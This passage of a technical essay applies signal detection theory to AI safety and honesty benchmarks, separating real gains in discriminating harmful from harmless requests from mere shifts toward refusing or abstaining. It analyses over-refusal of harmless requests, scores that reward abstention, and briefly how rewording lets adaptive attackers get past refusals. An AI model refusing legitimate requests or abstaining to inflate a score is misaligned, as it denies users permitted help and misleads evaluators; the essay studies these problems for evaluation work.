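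*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, looked for underlying traits that could explain the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. It found three interpretable factors, including truthfulness and "refusal strictness". This suggests that models' safety scores differ partly because some models refuse more readily than others. Strictness need not be the same as the criterion c, though, since a model that recognises harmful requests better can also refuse more of them.

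### Two rates side by side

Reporting both rates solves much of the problem if readers look at both. Scale AI publishes a risk score and an over-refusal score for each model on FORTRESS, a set of harmful and harmless requests. But it ranks the models by risk and puts over-refusal in brackets. The invented model would climb this ranking when its criterion fell, and readers could tell why only from the score in brackets.

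*Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio (2026), scores harmless and hazardous prompts separately and repeats the test after a model's release. Its 542 prompts, written by biologists, range from catastrophic risks to ordinary biology. In early November, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. The score for hazardous prompts is also needed to tell whether the criterion moved or discrimination improved. If only the criterion had moved, refusals of hazardous prompts would have fallen, for instance from 95% to 87%. If refusals had stayed at 95%, d' would have risen by about 0.5.

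### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched a safety index on December 1, 2026. According to its *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones because a model that refused everything would otherwise rank first. The two are combined in a "refusal-weighted mean". The company justifies the extra weight on refusals on the grounds that the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It excludes areas where the right response is a matter of judgement, such as bias and manipulation.

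The index draws on five test sets:

- FORTRESS-AA
- CyberSecEval-AA
- Iris Safety-AA
- OR-Bench-AA
- AA-Safety-Adversarial, which Artificial Analysis developed to test whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques

Any mean that favours refusals fails the fixed-d' test, whatever its exact weights. Lowering c from +0.5 to −0.5 simply swaps the two rates, 69.1% and 93.3%, so the mean must rise if refusals count for more. For an arithmetic mean that gives refusals a weight of w, the rise is

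(2w − 1) × 24.2 percentage points

which is 4.8 points at w = 0.6 and 12.1 at w = 0.75.

A weighted mean also determines which criterion earns the highest score. For a given d', that criterion is

c = ln[(1 − w)/w] / d'

If a score gives equal weight to refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, the best criterion is 0, and a model with a d' of 2 scores highest by refusing 16% of harmless requests. If refusing harmful requests gets two thirds of the weight, the best criterion is −0.35, and the same model scores highest by refusing 26% of harmless requests.

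Filters outside the model complicate the comparison further. Artificial Analysis sends requests to proprietary models through their developers' endpoints but runs open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers. A developer's filter may therefore block a request that the model would have answered. If such blocks count as refusals, the score measures the product as a whole, and it could rise because of a stricter filter without any change in the model's training.

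The cloud company Ubicloud instead excludes prompts that a provider blocked from its safety ranking and reports them separately. This isolates the model's behaviour but changes the set of prompts it is scored on. Suppose a filter blocks 40 of 100 harmful prompts and the model refuses 48 of the other 60. The model's refusal rate is then 80%, although the filter and the model together stopped 88 of the 100. If the filter caught the most obviously harmful prompts, the model was also scored on a harder set than an unfiltered model was.

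### What OR-Bench adds

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) supplies harmless requests in large numbers, which safety tests long lacked. Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, then rewrote each one as five prompts that should be harmless but still sound alarming. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was safe. If they flagged a rewrite as unsafe, a model without safety moderation answered it, and the rewrite counted as safe if the answer was safe.

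This produced 80,000 harmless prompts. The team also made a hard set of about 1,000 and about 600 harmful prompts. Across 32 models, refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts had a rank correlation of 0.89.

The harmful and harmless prompts are not matched pairs. Each harmless prompt began as a harmful one, but the harmful set consists of other prompts, mainly rewrites that the moderators rejected. Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest's unsafe prompts as close counterparts of its safe ones. The *Safety Index* uses harmful and harmless requests about the same type of harm, but these can still differ in wording, length and difficulty.

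The hard set is also one-sided. It contains safe prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models refused, but there was no matching selection of harmful prompts that models answered. This selection raises F, lowers d' and puts the models used for it at a disadvantage. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of the hard set but 73% of the full set.

Choosing prompts for the hard set because models refused them may also have concentrated labelling mistakes there. Cui and colleagues estimate that if 10% of the rewrites were harmful, 1.8% of those that passed moderation would be harmful. They put the true share of harmful rewrites below 10%, so 1.8% is an upper limit. But 1.8% of 80,000 is about 1,450 prompts, more than the whole hard set, and models are especially likely to refuse harmful prompts. Some of the apparent false alarms could therefore be correct refusals.

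Even so, the published rates are enough to run a version of the fixed-d' test on real models. The table shows d', c and both means, recomputed from the hard set and the harmful set.

| | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d' | c | Equal-weight mean | Two thirds on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, first 2023 release | 94.7% | 57.4% | 1.43 | −0.90 | 68.7% | 77.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2024 release | 62.1% | 12.7% | 1.45 | +0.42 | 74.7% | 70.5% |
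| Claude 3 Opus | 98.1% | 91.0% | 0.73 | −1.71 | 53.6% | 68.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.0% | 43.8% | 2.04 | −0.86 | 76.6% | 83.4% |

Between the two releases of GPT-3.5 Turbo, c rose by 1.3 and d' hardly changed. The equal-weight mean rose six points but the refusal-weighted mean fell seven, so a developer could announce progress or decline from the same data by choosing the weights.

The Claude models show the opposite failure. A score based only on harmful requests would rate Claude 3.5 Sonnet slightly below Claude 3 Opus, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused less than half as many harmless requests. The selection probably exaggerates this improvement, because Claude 3 Opus was already available when Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out, while the team was building the dataset.

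### Scores for honesty

For factual questions, let N be the number of questions, C the number of right answers, X the number of wrong answers, and R the number of right answers the model withheld. In the earlier example, the model knew the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. Here is how common scores respond to the same changes in c and d'.

| Score | Formula | Before | Criterion moved | Discrimination improved |
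|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers among all questions | X/N | 12.3% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Hallucination rate (Artificial Analysis) | X/(N − C) | 28.0% | 4.6% | 6.1% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | C/(C + X) | 81.9% | 93.9% | 95.4% |
| Right answers among all questions | C/N | 56.0% | 41.5% | 56.0% |
| F1 | 2C/(2C + X + R) | 87.3% | 79.7% | 94.4% |
| Net score | 100(C − X)/N | 43.7 | 38.8 | 53.3 |

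Only the rates of wrong answers and the accuracy on attempted questions improve when the criterion moves. The hallucination rate even improves more from a moved criterion than from a real improvement in the model. Withholding a right answer enlarges the rate's denominator, so an unnecessary abstention lowers the rate.

TruthfulQA, published in 2021, had this problem. Its 817 questions invite common misconceptions, and its original scoring counted "I have no comment" as truthful, so a model that never answered would have scored as perfectly truthful. TruthfulQA therefore also reported the share of answers that were both truthful and informative. If every abstention is truthful but uninformative, the invented model's truthfulness rises from 87.7% to 97.3% when its criterion moves, while the combined score falls from 56.0% to 41.5%. The two figures together reveal that the criterion moved, but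 the combined score alone would look like a loss of knowledge.

In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) had 11 models list the information that each TruthfulQA question required and rate their confidence in each item. The models answered, in multiple-choice form, only if their average confidence reached a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased selective accuracy, the accuracy on attempted questions, from 88.5% to 89.7%. Wrong answers fell by 2 percentage points, from 10.9% to 8.9% of all questions, but right answers fell by about 5 points, from about 83.6% to 78.6%.

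Şenol also checked the abstentions at the higher threshold and found that in 69% of them the model would have answered correctly. Combined with the error rate when the models had to answer, that 69% gives a d' of only about 0.8. Selective accuracy still improved, for the same reason that the lineup ratio rises when witnesses choose less often.

F1 takes withheld answers into account, but it can still rank methods by their criterion. Altinisik and colleagues report an F1 of 91.2 for Gemma-2-9B trained with VeriFY when the loss excluded everything up to the last false answer, and 90.6 when it excluded nothing. Recomputing d' reverses the order, with 1.63 for the first version and 1.78 for the second. The first version has the higher F1 because it abstains less, with a c of +0.77 compared with +0.38.

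The effect on F1 also depends on the difficulty of the test. If the invented model knew only 200 of the 1,000 answers, lowering c would raise F1 from 58.9% to 70.6% instead of reducing it. A method that mainly makes a model abstain more can therefore look worse than other methods on easy questions and better on hard ones.

### Subtracting points for errors

The best-known score that penalises errors comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis now calls this index the net score. It adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for an abstention. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that never answers gets 0.

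This score is a weighted mean in disguise. If a model knows a share k of the answers, its net score is

100 × [k(1 − F) + (1 − k)H − (1 − k)]

so the questions the model doesn't know determine the weight on abstaining. If it knows a third of the answers, two thirds of the weight falls on H, exactly as in the refusal-weighted mean. When c falls from +0.5 to −0.5, the net score rises if the model knows fewer than half of the answers and falls if it knows more. With 200 known answers out of 1,000, it goes from −6.0 to +8.5.

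Even random abstention can raise the net score on a hard test. By this formula, the SimpleQA rates that Kalai and colleagues published give o4-mini a score of −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini a score of −4. If o4-mini had abstained at random on 52% of the questions, it would have scored about −25, closing more than half of the gap between the two models without any knowledge of which answers were wrong. Its accuracy on attempted questions would have stayed at 24%, compared with 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, so selective accuracy does at least show when abstentions carry no information.

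The net score and the hallucination rate rank models differently in the newest results, from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and answered 79% of the questions correctly at its highest effort setting. It therefore answered about 12% incorrectly, for a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%.

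LFM3-1.7B is tiny, so it probably got its low rate by declining most questions, not by distinguishing exceptionally well between those it would get right and those it would get wrong. A model that answered nothing would have a rate of 0%. Another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard in early September.

The net score can also rise because a model knows more. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 with 67% of its answers right, so about 24% must have been wrong and the other 9% were abstentions or partial answers. That last share is also about 9% for Claude Fable 5.2, so its higher score doesn't come from abstaining more. A gain in knowledge could explain it without any change in discrimination. The comparison is approximate because version 1.1 of the benchmark removed questions that had become too easy.

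Scores that use a model's confidence contain more information than scores that only count answers. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a Decision Score that runs from 0 to 100 for each question. Right answers score above 50 and wrong ones below 50, and the model's confidence determines where in each half the score falls. The average Decision Score can still change if a model becomes more or less confident about everything, however well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In the same release, Artificial Analysis varies the wording of the "I don't know" option across ten alternatives, so that results depend less on a model's reaction to one phrase.

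### Choosing a product and measuring what training taught

A weighted score can reasonably be defended because its weights make explicit which errors matter more. Someone choosing a model for a children's website may accept many unnecessary refusals to avoid one harmful answer. Jackson and colleagues recommend choosing models according to the demands of the use case. An equal-weight mean also involves a judgement, that both kinds of error matter equally, which may be a poor one for that website.

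The weights should still suit the buyer. Suppose 1 in 100 requests is harmful and the model's error rates in use match those in the test. Giving correct refusals of harmful requests two thirds of the weight then makes one harmful answer count as much as 198 unnecessary refusals. That ratio may be right for instructions on making a nerve agent and too high for mild insults.

Penalties can also serve as incentives for model developers. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to change their scoring so that guessing no longer raises a model's score, instead of adding more tests for hallucination. A developer who responds by making a model abstain more has done what the new scoring is meant to encourage, even if d' stays the same, because users receive fewer false answers to hard questions.

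Measuring the effect of training is a different task from choosing a model. Suppose one model has a d' of 2 and a c of −0.5, and another has a d' of 2.4 and a c of +0.6. With two thirds of the weight on refusing harmful requests, the first scores 85.3% and the second 80.5%. A buyer who agrees with the weights and can't change either model should choose the first. But the second separates harmful from harmless requests better, and lowering its criterion to −0.29, which a system prompt might do, would raise its score to 89.4%. Changing the first model's criterion could not raise its score above 85.5%.

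## How should an evaluation be built to tell the two apart?

To tell whether fine-tuning improved a model's discrimination or only made it more conservative, we need its refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests, both before and after fine-tuning. These four rates can still be misleading, and the protocol in the table addresses each possible reason in turn.

| Step | What it rules out |
|---|---|
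| 1. Test the same model before and after training | Differences in size, pretraining or outside filters |
| 2. Use boundary pairs of graded difficulty | Recognition of subjects or style instead of harm |
| 3. Use requests unlike those in the training data | Memorised requests or quirks of one data set |
| 4. Sample each request several times | Luck, or replies that have only become more consistent |
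| 5. Trace an ROC curve | A criterion shift that looks like a change in d' |
| 6. Compute confidence intervals for the changes in d' and c | Chance |
| 7. Try to match the trained model with a system prompt | A gain that needed no training |

The same steps work for abstentions if the labels for known and unknown questions come from the model being tested, since labels from an earlier version become outdated.

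### Matched and unseen requests

For a fair comparison before and after training, the system prompt, temperature and outside filters must stay the same. Filters can block more requests than the model itself refuses. On OR-Bench's hard set of harmless requests, Jordan found that the provider's classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, while the model refused another 6.2%. If the filter changed between the two tests, its effect could easily be mistaken for an effect of training.

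Boundary pairs, like those about political manipulation, stop a model from scoring well just by recognising the subject. FLIPACT, Dong and colleagues' test of whether models can judge when using a tool is a good idea, goes further. Many of its questions come in sets of four that cross two tools with two situations. A humidifier helps a very dry room and harms a dangerously wet one, while an industrial dehumidifier does the opposite, so a model can't work out the answer from the tool or the room alone. A refusal test could cross purpose with form in the same way, with half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones written as questions and the rest as instructions.

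The pairs should range from obvious to subtle because d' depends on how hard the requests are. Suppose the evidence for harm averages 0 for harmless requests, 1 for subtle harmful ones and 3 for blatant ones, and the model refuses above 1. It then refuses 16% of the harmless requests, 50% of the subtle ones and 98% of the blatant ones. The same model's d' is 2.2 if 80% of the harmful requests in a test are blatant, but 1.2 if only 20% are. Gupta and Tanwisuth's d' values changed when they kept only 28 of their requests. Values from different tests are therefore not comparable, and a test should report d' separately for each level of difficulty.

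Such a scale could follow Gondil's set of requests, which has ten topics, five levels of harm and two paraphrases of each request. The levels an author assigns may not affect a model's answers, however. Dong and colleagues scored each action from −3 to +3 by how much it improved the situation, but the models' answers depended almost entirely on whether the action made things worse, and very little on how much worse. A useful check is to compare d' for the pairs labelled easy and those labelled hard. If it is no higher for the easy pairs, the labels don't measure difficulty for that model.

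Holding back part of a data set is necessary but may not be enough. Dong and colleagues trained four models on half of FLIPACT and tested them on the other half, which shared no tools or situations with the first. Accuracy on the held-out half rose by 17 to 24 percentage points, and discrimination improved in all four models. On other tests of when to act, however, d' rose in some models and fell in others, and training on shuffled labels produced changes of similar size. A researcher who tested only on the held-out half would have concluded that the models had become better in general at judging when to act. At least one set of test pairs should therefore come from a different source than the training data.

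### Several replies to each request

A model often responds differently to the same request. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) collected 20 replies to each of 876 harmful requests from four small models, at temperatures from 0 to 1. For 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model, the replies did not all get the same label (refusal, partial answer or full answer). A single reply from Llama 3.1 8B matched the label based on all 20 replies only 92.5% of the time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) collected 100 replies per prompt and found that tests with three or fewer replies per prompt underestimate how often a model fails.

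Repeated replies also show how often the model refuses each request, which helps detect a gain in d' that comes only from consistency. Suppose a model's average tendency to refuse separates harmful from harmless requests with a d' of 2.5, and random variation between replies has a standard deviation of 1 on the same scale. The d' for single replies is then 2.5/√2, or 1.8. A lower temperature might halve the random variation without any training, which would raise the d' for single replies to 2.2 but leave the ranking of requests by refusal rate unchanged.

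Each prompt should be sent in a separate conversation. In *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models*, Gupta initially reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 produced a cascade of refusals to ambiguous prompts, but this turned out to be an artefact of sending the prompts one after another in the same session.

Asking the model to judge each request with a yes or no is a riskier way to get a graded measure, because some models prefer one of the two words. Dong and colleagues checked for this by reversing their questions, for instance asking whether using the tool would be a mistake. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, a preference for "No" explained nearly all of the apparent reluctance to act.

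### The slope of the z-ROC line

The formula for d' assumes that the evidence varies equally among harmful and harmless requests. If it doesn't, d' changes when only the criterion moves. To see why, let the evidence have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for harmless requests, and a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ for harmful ones. With a cut-off at k, z(F) = −k and z(H) = (μ − k)/σ, so

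z(H) = μ/σ + s × z(F), where s = 1/σ

Plotting z(H) against z(F) therefore gives a straight line, the z-ROC line, with slope s. Subtracting z(F) from both sides gives

d' = μ/σ + (s − 1) × z(F)

d' stays the same along the line only when s is 1. With μ = 2 and σ = 1.25, for example, the slope s is 0.8. A cut-off of 2 gives a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, for a d' of 2.0. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 raises the hit rate to 88.5% and the false-alarm rate to 30.9%, and d' falls to 1.7. The model would seem worse at recognising harm, although it had only become more conservative.

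Slopes of about 0.8 are typical in tests of human memory. Cacioli found slopes from 0.52 to 0.84 for language models answering factual questions, but slopes for refusals could differ. Gupta and Tanwisuth drew ROC curves for refusals, but calculated them from d' with the slope fixed at 1. Mixing blatant and subtle harmful requests can also lower the slope, because it spreads out the evidence for harm. This is another reason to report levels of difficulty separately.

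The remedy is a measure called d_a:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

In the example it is 1.77 at both cut-offs. Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026), in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, simulated memory experiments in which two conditions differed only in their criterion. With a slope of 0.8, 100 participants and 256 trials per condition, d' produced a false difference in discrimination almost every time. Collecting more data made this worse because the false difference became easier to detect. d_a kept false positives near the intended 5% in most simulations with normal distributions, but not when the distributions were rectangular. The area under an ROC curve drawn with straight lines between points also produced false differences when the shift in criterion was large.

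Estimating s requires at least three points on the curve. Researchers can get them by sampling ten replies to each request and counting the request as refused if at least three, six or nine of the replies are refusals, with each threshold giving one point. Varying the system prompt also gives several points, but some prompts change discrimination too, and so can changing the temperature.

The same algebra helps in judging earlier results. If only the criterion changes, d' moves by (s − 1) times the change in z(F). For the refusal-only run by López-Ávila and colleagues, a slope of 0.87 would explain all of the apparent fall in d' from 2.69 to 2.35. For Llama 3 8B trained on the hardest WildJailbreak prompts, where d' fell from 1.96 to 1.05, the slope would have to be 0.48, slightly below any that Cacioli found. To explain the higher d' after training with boundary pairs, the slope would have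 to be below 0.2. Unequal variance therefore explains the small fall in d' well, but explains the large gain very poorly.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 400 held-out boundary pairs, each with one harmful and one harmless request. The developer sends every request ten times to three versions of a model: the model before training, that same model with a safety instruction in its system prompt, and the model after training. The developer used other pairs to choose an instruction that would produce about the same hit rate as the training. The table uses invented numbers to show how many of the 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests each version refused at least three, six or nine times.

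| | Harmful: 3, 6, 9 times | Harmless: 3, 6, 9 times |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 296, 250, 200 | 46, 22, 9 |
| Before training, with safety instruction | 360, 333, 296 | 138, 85, 46 |
| After training | 360, 333, 295 | 50, 24, 10 |

Each row gives three points on a curve. Fitting a line to the z values of each row's points gives slopes of 0.81, 0.80 and 0.81. The next table uses the middle cut-off, the log-linear correction and a common slope of 0.81.

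| | H | F | d' | c | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.5% | 5.5% | 1.91 | +0.64 | 1.76 |
| Before training, with safety instruction | 83.3% | 21.3% | 1.76 | −0.08 | 1.76 |
| After training | 83.3% | 6.0% | 2.51 | +0.29 | 2.43 |

The safety instruction seems to reduce d' by 0.15, but d_a, which doesn't assume equal variances, is unchanged, so the instruction moved only the criterion. Training raised d' by 0.60 and d_a by 0.67. It also lowered c by 0.34, although the false-alarm rate F hardly changed, because c is measured from the midpoint between the two distributions and that midpoint moved.

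With n requests of each kind, the variance of z(H) is approximately

H(1 − H) / [n × φ(z(H))²]

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve, and the same formula applies to F. Adding the four variances, as if the four sets of results were independent, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.94 for the change in d' and −0.51 to −0.17 for the change in c. With 100 pairs, the intervals would be twice as wide, and the one for d' would include zero.

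The results aren't independent, because both versions answer the same requests and the two requests in a pair share a subject. A bootstrap accounts for this by drawing 400 pairs at random with replacement, keeping all the replies to each pair together, and recalculating the slope and the changes in d', d_a and c. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the recalculated values forms the interval for each measure. Treating ten replies to one request as ten separate requests would make the intervals far too narrow. Zhang and colleagues did much the same for their blank images, but they resampled harmful and harmless requests separately because their requests were not paired.

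The comparison with the safety instruction requires the fewest assumptions. Both versions refuse 333 harmful requests, but the trained model refuses 24 harmless ones and the instructed model refuses 85. Their refusal rates on harmless requests differ by 15 percentage points, with an interval of about 11 to 20, and this difference does not depend on d' or the slope. A real evaluation should try several instructions because their effects vary widely between models.

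Researchers can also test the protocol on training designed to move only the criterion. Dong and colleagues changed the activations of four models to make them more likely to act, then trained the original models to imitate the changed copies. On other tests, the criterion moved in the same direction, while the area under the ROC curve changed by less than 0.02. A protocol that showed a large gain in discrimination from such training would need to be fixed.

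### Judges and mislabelled replies

A judge that makes the same errors before and after training will understate improvements. Suppose it mislabels 5% of refusals as answers and 5% of answers as refusals. If c is 0, a true d' of 2 appears as 1.73 and a true d' of 3 as 2.45, so a gain of 1 appears as 0.72.

Errors that change with training are more dangerous because they can make a shift appear where none happened. Jordan compared a search for stock refusal phrases with a judge model. GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was 32.8% by the search and 20.9% by the judge, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered. For Claude Opus 5, which refuses more conversationally, the rate was 7.0% by the search and 11.5% by the judge. If an evaluation searched for phrases, training that only changed how a model words its refusals would therefore seem to move its criterion.

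Definitions of refusal can differ as much as judges do. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if the model says it will not help, even if it then helps. Gupta and Tanwisuth's judge labels the same reply as compliance under one version of its instructions.

People should therefore check a sample of replies from all four groups (harmful and harmless, before and after) without knowing which version wrote them. If the judge misses a share m of refusals and wrongly labels a share f of answers as refusals, the observed hit rate can be corrected with

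H = (observed H − f) / (1 − m − f)

and likewise for F, using the values of m and f for each group.

### Partial answers and clarifying questions

The simplest way to handle partial answers is to calculate every measure twice, once counting them as refusals and once as answers, with the same rule for harmful and harmless requests. This gives two points on the ROC curve if partial answers fall between full answers and refusals on the same scale of evidence. Using the same rule for both kinds of request also avoids inflating d' by counting partial answers as hits but not as false alarms.

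Clarifying questions don't fit on this scale because they come before the decision whether to help. The evaluation should answer them with a prepared reply that reveals or disguises the purpose of a harmful request, or gives an innocent explanation for a harmless one. It should then count the model's final response as the decision. It should also report separately how often the model asks questions, since unnecessary ones also take up users' time.

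### Disputed requests and adaptive attackers

Better labelling can't settle some disagreements about what is harmful. López-Ávila and colleagues point out that a civics tutor and a public-sector assistant may need different boundaries within the same subject. Copyright requests are another example. In Larsen's test, Llama 3.1 8B replied inconsistently to 89% of them, possibly because it is unclear whether reproducing a protected text is harmful.

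An evaluation should therefore state its policy in advance and apply it to both versions of the model. Several people should label the requests independently. The requests they disagree on are useful only as a separate group with its own refusal rate. Jordan similarly separated 1,149 controversial prompts from 5,914 harmless and 601 harmful ones. If disputed requests count toward H or F, a model that follows a different but reasonable policy can seem to discriminate badly.

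A fixed test doesn't capture adaptive attackers, who can change a request after the model refuses it. Zhang and colleagues explicitly limited their study to users who send each request once and don't adapt. Even repeating the same request helps an attacker. If a model answers a harmful request 2% of the time, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

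Rewording can do more damage because it lowers the evidence for harm. With d' = 3 and c = 0, a model answers 7% of harmful requests. A disguise that lowers the evidence by 1.5 standard deviations raises this to 50%. Lowering c to −0.5 would reduce the 50% to 31%, but the model would then refuse 16% of undisguised harmless requests, up from 7%.

Robustness therefore needs its own test, in which attackers have the same number of attempts against each version and can adapt to its replies. Replaying attacks developed against the earlier version would favour the trained version. The test should also include harmless requests disguised in the same ways as the successful attacks, since a model could resist the attacks by refusing anything that looks disguised.

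### When is a more conservative model the right choice?

As with police lineups, the best criterion depends on how common each kind of case is and how costly each mistake is. If p is the share of requests that are harmful, the formula for the best cut-off becomes

β = [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false refusal / cost of a miss)

With equal variances, evidence at a cut-off with criterion c is e^(d' × c) times as likely to come from a harmful request as from a harmless one. Setting this ratio equal to β gives the formula in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*:

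c = ln(β)/d'

Suppose d' is 2 and answering a harmful request is 100 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. If 1% of requests are harmful, β is 99/100 and the best c is about 0. If 0.1% are harmful, β is about 10 and the best c is about 1.15. These shares are assumed, and a developer would need to estimate the real one from its own traffic.

A test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests hides this difference, because accuracy on it is always highest at c = 0. The table compares three policies for a model with d' = 2 that receives a million requests, of which 0.1% are harmful. It expresses the total loss as an equivalent number of false refusals.

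| | Accuracy on a balanced test | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 84% | 159 | 158,000 | 174,000 |
| c = +1.15 | 71% | 560 | 16,000 | 72,000 |
| Never refuse | 50% | 1,000 | 0 | 100,000 |

The criterion that looks best on the balanced test is the worst of the three in practice, because it prevents most of the harm only by refusing almost 160,000 people with legitimate requests.

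A more conservative model is the right choice whenever the present c is above ln(β)/d'. If a miss were 10,000 times as bad as a false refusal, as it might be for instructions on making a biological weapon, the best c in the same example would be −1.15. The best c would also be lower for users who send harmful requests more often. Because it can differ by subject and by user, a single criterion for all requests will be too high for some and too low for others.

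Better discrimination eases the trade-off in choosing a criterion. With d' = 4 and the original costs, the best c is 0.58, and the total cost falls from 72,000 to about 13,000, which is lower than any criterion could achieve at d' = 2.

Boundary pairs are a good way to measure what training changed, but choosing the criterion for a product requires a random sample of real traffic. Most real requests are much easier than boundary pairs, so a model that refuses 16% of the harmless requests in the pairs may refuse very few ordinary ones. If 0.1% of real requests are harmful, finding about 100 harmful ones means labelling 100,000.
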